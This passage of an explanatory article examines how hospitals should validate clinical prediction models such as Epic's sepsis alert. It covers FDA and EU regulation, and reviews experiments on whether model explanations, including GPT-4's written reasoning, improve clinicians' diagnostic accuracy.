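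The proportion of alerts that are right depends on how common the condition is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At Michigan, 4.1 percent of patients developed sepsis (the prevalence). The alert fired for 60 percent of them (its sensitivity) and did not fire for 83 percent of the other patients (its specificity), so about 13 percent of the patients with alerts had sepsis. At a hospital where only 2 percent of patients develop sepsis, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 7 percent of the patients with alerts would have it.

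Hospitals should also check calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual rates. If the pneumonia model is well calibrated, about 20 in 100 patients given a 20 percent risk of death will die. If every group's death rate at another hospital were half the predicted rate, the model would still rank the groups correctly, but with a threshold of 20 percent it would send alerts for patients whose real risk was 10 percent. The scores from Epic's second version run from 0 to 100 but are not probabilities, so a doctor should not read a score of 30 as a 30 percent risk.

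Results for subgroups can show which patients a model's errors affect most. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston without adjusting it to local records. With a threshold of 25, it identified 67 percent of sepsis cases among patients over 69 but 35 percent (19 of 54) among those under 34. It also sent alerts for about a third of the older patients who did not have sepsis. Performance was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

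Hospitals have to repeat these checks because diseases, treatments and record-keeping change. The model's alerts can also change which patients are counted as having sepsis. Researchers often count a patient only if doctors ordered antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If alerts lead doctors to order more of these, more patients will meet the definition and the model will seem more accurate. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed.

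A model can stay in use after a bad result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model. Outside tests sometimes agree with the vendor's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined studies of another Epic model, which predicts whether patients will deteriorate, and found an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.80 in the company's own tests.

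### From average results to one patient

A doctor who receives an alert wants to know whether this patient is about to develop sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues show that a model can do well in validation and still be a poor guide to this. They first judged the model by patient, as most studies do. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for every true one.

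They then checked, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to the doctor's situation, because she can't tell which score came just before sepsis until she knows when sepsis began. But the result depends on the period chosen and on local adjustment. Wong and colleagues' versions, which each health system had adjusted, had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for predicting sepsis within 12 hours.

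Even a figure for the right kind of alert is an average. Testing smaller groups brings it closer to the individual, but the groups soon become too small for a precise estimate. A test of the invented pneumonia model on 10,000 patients would include only about 50 younger people with low blood pressure and asthma. If 15 of them died, the true risk could plausibly be between 18 and 45 percent. Those deaths would give the hospital just enough evidence to doubt the model's prediction of 17 percent.

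Validation also can't reveal a mistake in one patient's record. A local explanation can help a doctor find such a mistake, but establishing that the patient is safe still takes an examination. How much explanation a hospital should ask for therefore depends on what staff could do with it.

| Use | Evidence to ask for first | Explanation worth having |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting irregular heartbeats | Tests on the hospital's own recordings, and a trial if errors are dangerous | Global checks before use |
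| Warning that a ward patient may deteriorate | Local results by subgroup, and the number of false alerts | The inputs to the model, and the entries that moved this patient's score |
| Alerting an emergency dispatcher | A trial with dispatchers | Highlighted words, if a trial shows that they help |
| Allocating scarce dialysis machines | Evidence that the criteria are medically sound and applied consistently | A readable rule, published in advance |

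### What regulators require

American law lets some software avoid regulation as a medical device by explaining its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives guidance on this exemption, which Congress created in 2016. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January. To qualify, software must support health professionals without analysing medical images, and it must let them independently review the basis for its recommendations. This review is meant to ensure that professionals do not "rely primarily" on the software when diagnosing or treating a patient, in the statutory wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy.

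The review does not require attributions or counterfactuals. According to another law firm, Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends stating what the software is for, which patients it suits and what inputs it needs, and explaining in plain language how the developers built and validated it. A doctor reading such an account of the pneumonia model could learn that everyone in the data had received hospital treatment, which would help her more with the asthma rule than a precise attribution of minus 3.

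Urgency can rule out the exemption. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA may consider independent review impossible when a decision is "time-critical", but that the agency has not defined the term. The FDA also considers how automated the software is, according to the National Law Review. A system like Copenhagen's would probably not qualify in the United States, even if it highlighted the words behind each alert.

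Software that fails to qualify is still legal, but the FDA can regulate it as a device. Opaque models can pass that process, but it may not supply the evidence that critics of explanations want instead. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that most AI devices had reached the market after their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, usually without a clinical trial.

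Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, any features that help explain its output and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. Article 13 does not require a separate explanation for every patient. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to override it and know about the tendency to rely on it too much.

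Medical software generally counts as high-risk under the Act if EU device law requires an outside body to assess it. The Act also lists systems that evaluate emergency calls as high-risk. Because of the postponements in 2026, a hospital should check when the duties start for its type of software. Until then, it can write the same requirements into its vendor contract, including results for patients like its own.

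## Test explanations with clinicians

An accurate explanation of a model can fail to improve a doctor's decisions, or can make them worse. Arguments over whether medicine needs explanations depend partly on guesses about how doctors would use them. Researchers can test these guesses by having clinicians decide cases with and without explanations and comparing the accuracy of their decisions.

### What a fair test compares

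To learn what an explanation adds, a hospital needs to compare doctors who see a prediction and an explanation with doctors who see the prediction alone. If it compares the first group only with doctors who have no software, any improvement might be due entirely to the prediction.

Some of the cases have to be ones that the model gets wrong. An explanation that merely makes doctors more willing to follow advice will raise their accuracy as long as the advice is usually right. If p is the share of cases that the model gets right,

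doctors' accuracy = p × (accuracy when the model is right) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when the model is wrong)

In a hypothetical example, doctors who see only a model's prediction decide correctly in 92 percent of the cases the model gets right and 60 percent of those it gets wrong. With an explanation, they follow the model more often, and the figures become 97 and 40 percent. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, the explanation raises the doctors' overall accuracy from 88.8 to 91.3 percent. If the model is right only 70 percent of the time, perhaps because the hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, the explanation lowers their accuracy from 82.4 to 79.9 percent. The two effects balance when the model is right 80 percent of the time. A test that used only correct predictions would show a gain of five points and miss the harm.

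Some published tests leave out cases in which the algorithm's advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only correct advice and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired people's performance.

A test should measure decisions as well as opinions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies that asked people to evaluate explanations of medical images. In 21, researchers collected opinions or had a few specialists inspect the explanations, without measuring whether anyone's diagnosis changed. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations affect how readily clinicians accept wrong predictions. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies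 of tools such as handheld ultrasound, which often help non-specialist staff. Two of these tools showed users an explanation, but nobody tested whether the users understood it or acted on it.

### Whether explanations improve accuracy

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 34 studies explicitly measured decisions, and the reviewers classify 23 of them as showing a positive effect. One of those 23 is an experiment in which the explanation added almost nothing, so the count is less encouraging than it looks.

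In that experiment, which Jin, Fatehi and colleagues published in 2024, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They worked first alone, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad saliency map. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5 percent alone, 87.7 percent with the prediction and 88.5 percent with both. Most of the gain came from the prediction, and the last 0.8 points could easily be due to chance. When the map led a neurosurgeon to change a decision, the change was wrong 31 percent of the time.

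Other well-run studies in the review were no more favourable. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer model, and they were less accurate with the detailed versions than with the simplest display. Most of the evidence is also weak. In 33 of the 51 studies, ten or fewer people evaluated the explanations, and the reviewers rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias.

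The best evidence that explanations help clinicians comes from skin cancer diagnosis. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, asked 76 dermatologists to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 16 images each. The model's explanations named features that dermatologists themselves use and marked where they appeared. Average accuracy, counting melanomas and moles equally, was 79.9 percent with the model's prediction alone and 82.7 percent with the explanation added, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

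All the dermatologists saw the explanations in the second round, on the same images as before, so some of the gain could have come from practice or a second look. Chanda and colleagues cite evidence that doctors are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, but people can get better at a task without remembering any particular image. Showing half of the dermatologists the explanations in the first round instead would have dealt with this. In a subgroup of 25 whose eye movements the researchers tracked, accuracy rose from 84.0 to 86.3 percent. That difference was not statistically significant, but the group was small and the gain was about the same size as in the whole sample.

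The group's earlier study found a smaller and inconclusive advantage for explanations. That study used a less accurate model and displayed every explanation the model produced, including low-confidence ones. In the later study, the dermatologists saw only the highest-confidence explanation. Leaving out the others may account for part of the benefit.

### Whether explanations expose a model's mistakes

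Many people want explanations mainly as a safeguard. If a model relies on something absurd, the explanation should reveal it, and the doctor should ignore the prediction. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this safeguard with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

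The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be a cause. They assessed two patients unaided, with 73.0 percent accuracy. They then assessed six with a model's predictions, three of them from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the clinicians also saw image explanations. The table gives the change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points.

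| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the explanations did little to prevent that harm, though the researchers had expected them to work. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers had made the faults obvious, with the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the patient's condition. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of explanations that pointed to low bone density in patients over 80.

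Jabbour and colleagues estimate that the explanations recovered 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The true effect could therefore range from a slight further loss to a recovery of more than half the lost accuracy. The study is strong evidence that these explanations were not an adequate safeguard, but they may have helped somewhat.

Hospital doctors' lack of expertise in reading X-rays may not explain this result, because Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) found a similar one with radiologists. Across 2,760 decisions about mammograms by 92 radiologists, neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues mention this experiment but left it out of their 51 studies because the researchers had drawn the explanations by hand. That is arguably an advantage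 here, since a faulty explanation method can't be blamed for the failure.

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, found a more subtle effect. They asked 31 medical geneticists to identify genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces, chosen so that the model was wrong about a third of them. Each geneticist answered first without the model's prediction and then with it. Thirteen of them also saw a saliency map and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth alongside the prediction.

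When the prediction was wrong, the geneticists' accuracy fell by about the same amount whether they saw the prediction alone (21.3 percentage points) or with an explanation (20.5). But their confidence fell more with the explanation, by 0.15 points on a five-point scale compared with 0.06. The explanations may have made some of them uneasy without changing their answers. With so few participants, this result only justifies further study.

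In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a model that had done well in the laboratory but was right about only 12 of 21 X-ray examinations from a real hospital. Forty radiographers and 54 students saw its heat maps and then its diagnoses. The feedback generally improved their accuracy, but not when the model was wrong. Their trust in the model fell during the study, so they had noticed that something was wrong, but a radiographer who distrusts a model in general still doesn't know which of its predictions to reject.

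Doctors may also fail to look at the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe. An explanation can help a doctor catch unsafe advice only if she examines it, and she has most reason to do so when she already suspects the advice.

### Whether experience corrects the model instead

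If explanations don't reveal a model's mistakes, doctors might still discover them by seeing how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two experiments without explanations. Doctors treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the doctor learned whether the patient had recovered.

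The patients' labels had no bearing on their recovery, with or without the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 percent recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

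| Experiment and label | Share of patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug, "highly sensitive" | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug, "less sensitive" | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Worthless drug, "highly sensitive" | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Worthless drug, "less sensitive" | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

Because the physicians followed the labels, they saw little of the evidence that the labels were wrong. In the first experiment, the average physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what would have happened without the drug. A hospital using the pneumonia model would have the same problem. If every patient with an alert gets intensive treatment, staff never see how those patients would have done without it.

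Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and doctors learn to rely on established classifications. That excuses the early decisions better than the ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 patients. The experiments also had no group without labels, so they can't show how much of the belief in the worthless drug came from the AI system. The gap of about 20 points between the two labels is harder to explain without the system's influence.

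### When a language model writes the explanation

A written explanation should be easier to check than a coloured patch, because it makes claims that a doctor can compare with the scan. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, using a short description and one or more CT or MRI images.

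The researchers assigned the radiologists at random to four groups. One group had no help. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the benefit could be large or negligible. Compared with radiologists who had no help, those who saw only the diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate and those who saw the list were 2.5 points more accurate, but both differences could be due to chance.

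However, the three groups did not receive equally good advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who copied the model's diagnoses without reading any of the reasoning would have scored 5 percentage points higher in the step-by-step group than in the diagnosis-only group.

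Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects, but their results differed by method. The reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The advantage disappeared when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of help were equally correct or equally wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 77.6 percent without help, 89.6 percent with the bare diagnosis, 95.8 percent with the list and 94.0 percent with the reasoning, and the differences between the forms of help were not significant. The researchers point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where help made the most difference. An experiment could separate the effects by fixing the diagnosis in advance and varying only the text that accompanies it.

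The researchers think the reasoning helped because it let radiologists recognise the model's errors. Their figures support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list. When the model's main diagnosis was wrong, radiologists adopted it in 63 to 80 percent of cases if they saw the list (depending on whether the justification was also wrong), 30 percent if they saw the reasoning, and 25 to 31 percent if they saw only the diagnosis. Radiologists therefore seem to have been no better at spotting a wrong diagnosis with the reasoning than with no explanation. The comparison is rough because the model was wrong about different cases in each format.

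The result for the list is more worrying, because doctors are taught to consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a radiologist who sees five diagnoses listed may assume the list is complete and stop thinking of others.

GPT-4 is also an old model now. When a newer model makes fewer mistakes, doctors gain more by following it, and their overall accuracy becomes an even worse measure of how they handle the remaining errors. The experiment did not test whether the written reasoning was faithful, but a radiologist can use a sound medical argument even if the model did not reach its answer that way.

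### What clinicians ask for and what helps them

Clinicians often like explanations that do little to improve their decisions. Among 275 professionals, being told that a system was explainable raised trust far more than being told that it was accurate. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that explicitly measured it, and clinicians found them useful in 20 of 22. Only two of the six studies that tested safety had a positive result. More trust is an improvement only when the predictions are correct. In a test with six clinicians, Gallée and colleagues (2024) found that explanations increased confidence in wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

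The review also describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of model output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Doctors can therefore call an explanation clear when they have misread it, so testing their understanding requires a few factual questions.

Summaries of this research need checking against the original studies, even when the reviewers are careful. In their review, Ud Din and colleagues describe the geneticists in Sümer and colleagues' study as highly satisfied with the explanations, but Sümer and colleagues report that the geneticists welcomed the predictions and were sceptical of the explanations. Someone who read only the review would count the study as support for saliency maps.

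Making an explanation less informative about the model can make it more popular with doctors. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) built explanations for a system that recommends insulin doses. They added medical knowledge to the explanation method as constraints until a panel of experts agreed that the explanations matched medical common sense. Experts then judged the explanations to be more correct. With the system's help, junior clinicians chose doses more accurately, while senior clinicians' accuracy hardly changed. Both groups became more confident.

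The constraints applied to the explanations, so they could make an explanation more plausible without changing the model it described. If a hospital constrained the pneumonia model's explanations this way, someone would sensibly add the rule that asthma can't lower a patient's risk. The model would still subtract 3 points for asthma, but doctors wouldn't learn this from the explanations.

Clinicians often tell researchers that they need something other than an explanation of how the model works. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and what to do about it within their existing work.

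The model's record on similar patients is one kind of information that meets this need. In a study of 272 people, seeing how a model had performed on similar past cases improved their decisions but not their reported understanding, so a survey of opinions would have missed the benefit. The record may help because it bears directly on a doctor's decision about whether to believe a particular prediction.

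In the earlier example of testing the pneumonia model on 10,000 patients, 15 of the 50 younger patients with low blood pressure and asthma died. The ward's screen could show that 30 percent of similar patients had died, although the model predicted 17 percent. A doctor who saw this would have a good reason to examine the patient, even if she knew nothing about how asthma affects the model's predictions.

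The result depends on which patients count as similar. Suppose the software matched patients on age and blood pressure but ignored asthma, and found 500 patients, 450 of them without asthma. If the model's predictions for those 450 are accurate, 90 of them died, which brings the total to 105 deaths, or 21 percent. The model's average prediction for all 500 is 19.7 percent, so it would look accurate, and clinicians would not see the warning. A hospital that reports performance on similar cases should show how many there were and which characteristics they share.

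### Why the results differ

The type of explanation probably matters. Ud Din and colleagues compare three studies of prostate scans. In two of them, each with ten participants, attribution maps did not help radiologists, and those in one study complained that the maps highlighted the wrong places. In the third, seven participants did better with explanations expressed in medical concepts. The groups were tiny and the studies differed in other ways, but the contrast would make sense if clinicians can dispute a named medical feature more easily than a coloured area.

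The reviewers also report that explanations based on examples had the most consistently positive results. The two studies that found a positive effect on safety, both by Cabitza and colleagues, tested explanations of this kind. In one, 16 clinicians saw similar past cases instead of a highlighted image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 percent. In the other, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against each diagnosis. Both designs make the doctor compare alternatives, which may be why they work. The largest study in favour of example-based explanations compared counterfactual images with two kinds of saliency map, but its 118 participants were not medical experts, so it is weak evidence about doctors.

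Expertise has less consistent effects. Junior clinicians gained most from the insulin system, but Chanda and colleagues found no relation between a dermatologist's experience and the benefit of explanations. Training may matter more for resisting wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation of breast imaging decisions, found that doctors with more advanced training were much less likely to over-rely on the AI (odds ratio 0.09). Only 20 residents took part, and they read descriptions of scans instead of looking at images. Medical knowledge alone can't prevent over-reliance, because all of Jabbour and colleagues' participants should have known that bone density doesn't diagnose pneumonia.

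Experiments with written cases may also differ from practice. A doctor answering an online survey has no other patients waiting but also nothing at stake, so she might study an explanation either more or less carefully than she would on a ward. Only four of the 51 studies in the review involved real or nearly real clinical work, and their results conflict. Carlile and colleagues (2020) gave 45 emergency physicians a model's predictions with heat maps for patients who might have COVID-19 pneumonia, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported better grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres, with explanations that appeared during the ultrasound scan. An ultrasound operator can respond to an explanation by looking again from another angle, which is harder for an emergency physician reading a finished X-ray.

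### A minimum test before deployment

A hospital can't wait for researchers to settle these questions, and a result from another hospital's software may not apply to its own. It can run a small test on past cases, where wrong advice can't harm anyone.

1. Name the decision that the explanation should improve. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, makes this its first question about any AI tool, and a tool that changes no decision needs no further testing.
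2. Collect past cases with known outcomes, including many that the model got wrong. Add cases from any group for which validation found poor results.
3. Recruit the staff who will use the software, and assign them at random to see the prediction alone or the prediction with the explanation. If possible, add a third group that sees the model's record on similar patients. Give every group the same predictions.
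4. Present the advice at the point in the work where staff will receive it, with the time they will really have.
5. Record what they decide and how long they take. Then ask a few factual questions about the explanation, and only afterwards ask whether they liked it.
6. Report accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions, and combine the two using the model's real error rate at the hospital.

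The last step is necessary because a useful test contains far more model errors than normal work does. With the invented figures from earlier, if half of the test predictions were wrong, accuracy would be 76 percent without the explanation and 68.5 percent with it. But in a hospital where the model is right 90 percent of the time, the explanation would raise accuracy. The hospital would still have to decide whether to accept more harm to patients whose predictions are wrong in exchange for better decisions about the rest.

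The number of decisions needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²

where a and b are the two groups' accuracies when the model is wrong. The figure 7.84 gives the test an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. To detect a fall from 60 to 40 percent, the hospital needs about 94 decisions in each group, or 12 clinicians who each see eight wrong predictions. To detect a fall from 60 to 50 percent, it needs about 385, or nearly 50 clinicians in each group. These are minimums, because decisions by the same person or about the same patient tend to resemble one another. A single hospital can therefore rule out a disastrous explanation, but it will usually have to join with others to measure a small benefit.

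If the explanation fails, the hospital can leave it out and tell staff how often the model is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that such warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI system's bias. The participants were 175 university students pretending to be clinicians, so the hospital should test the warning on its own staff in the same way.

An explanation that passes earlier testing still needs a trial on the wards, because staff may stop reading it after a few weeks or come to rely on it too much. Ud Din and colleagues found no study that followed clinicians over time or measured whether explanations improved patients' health.
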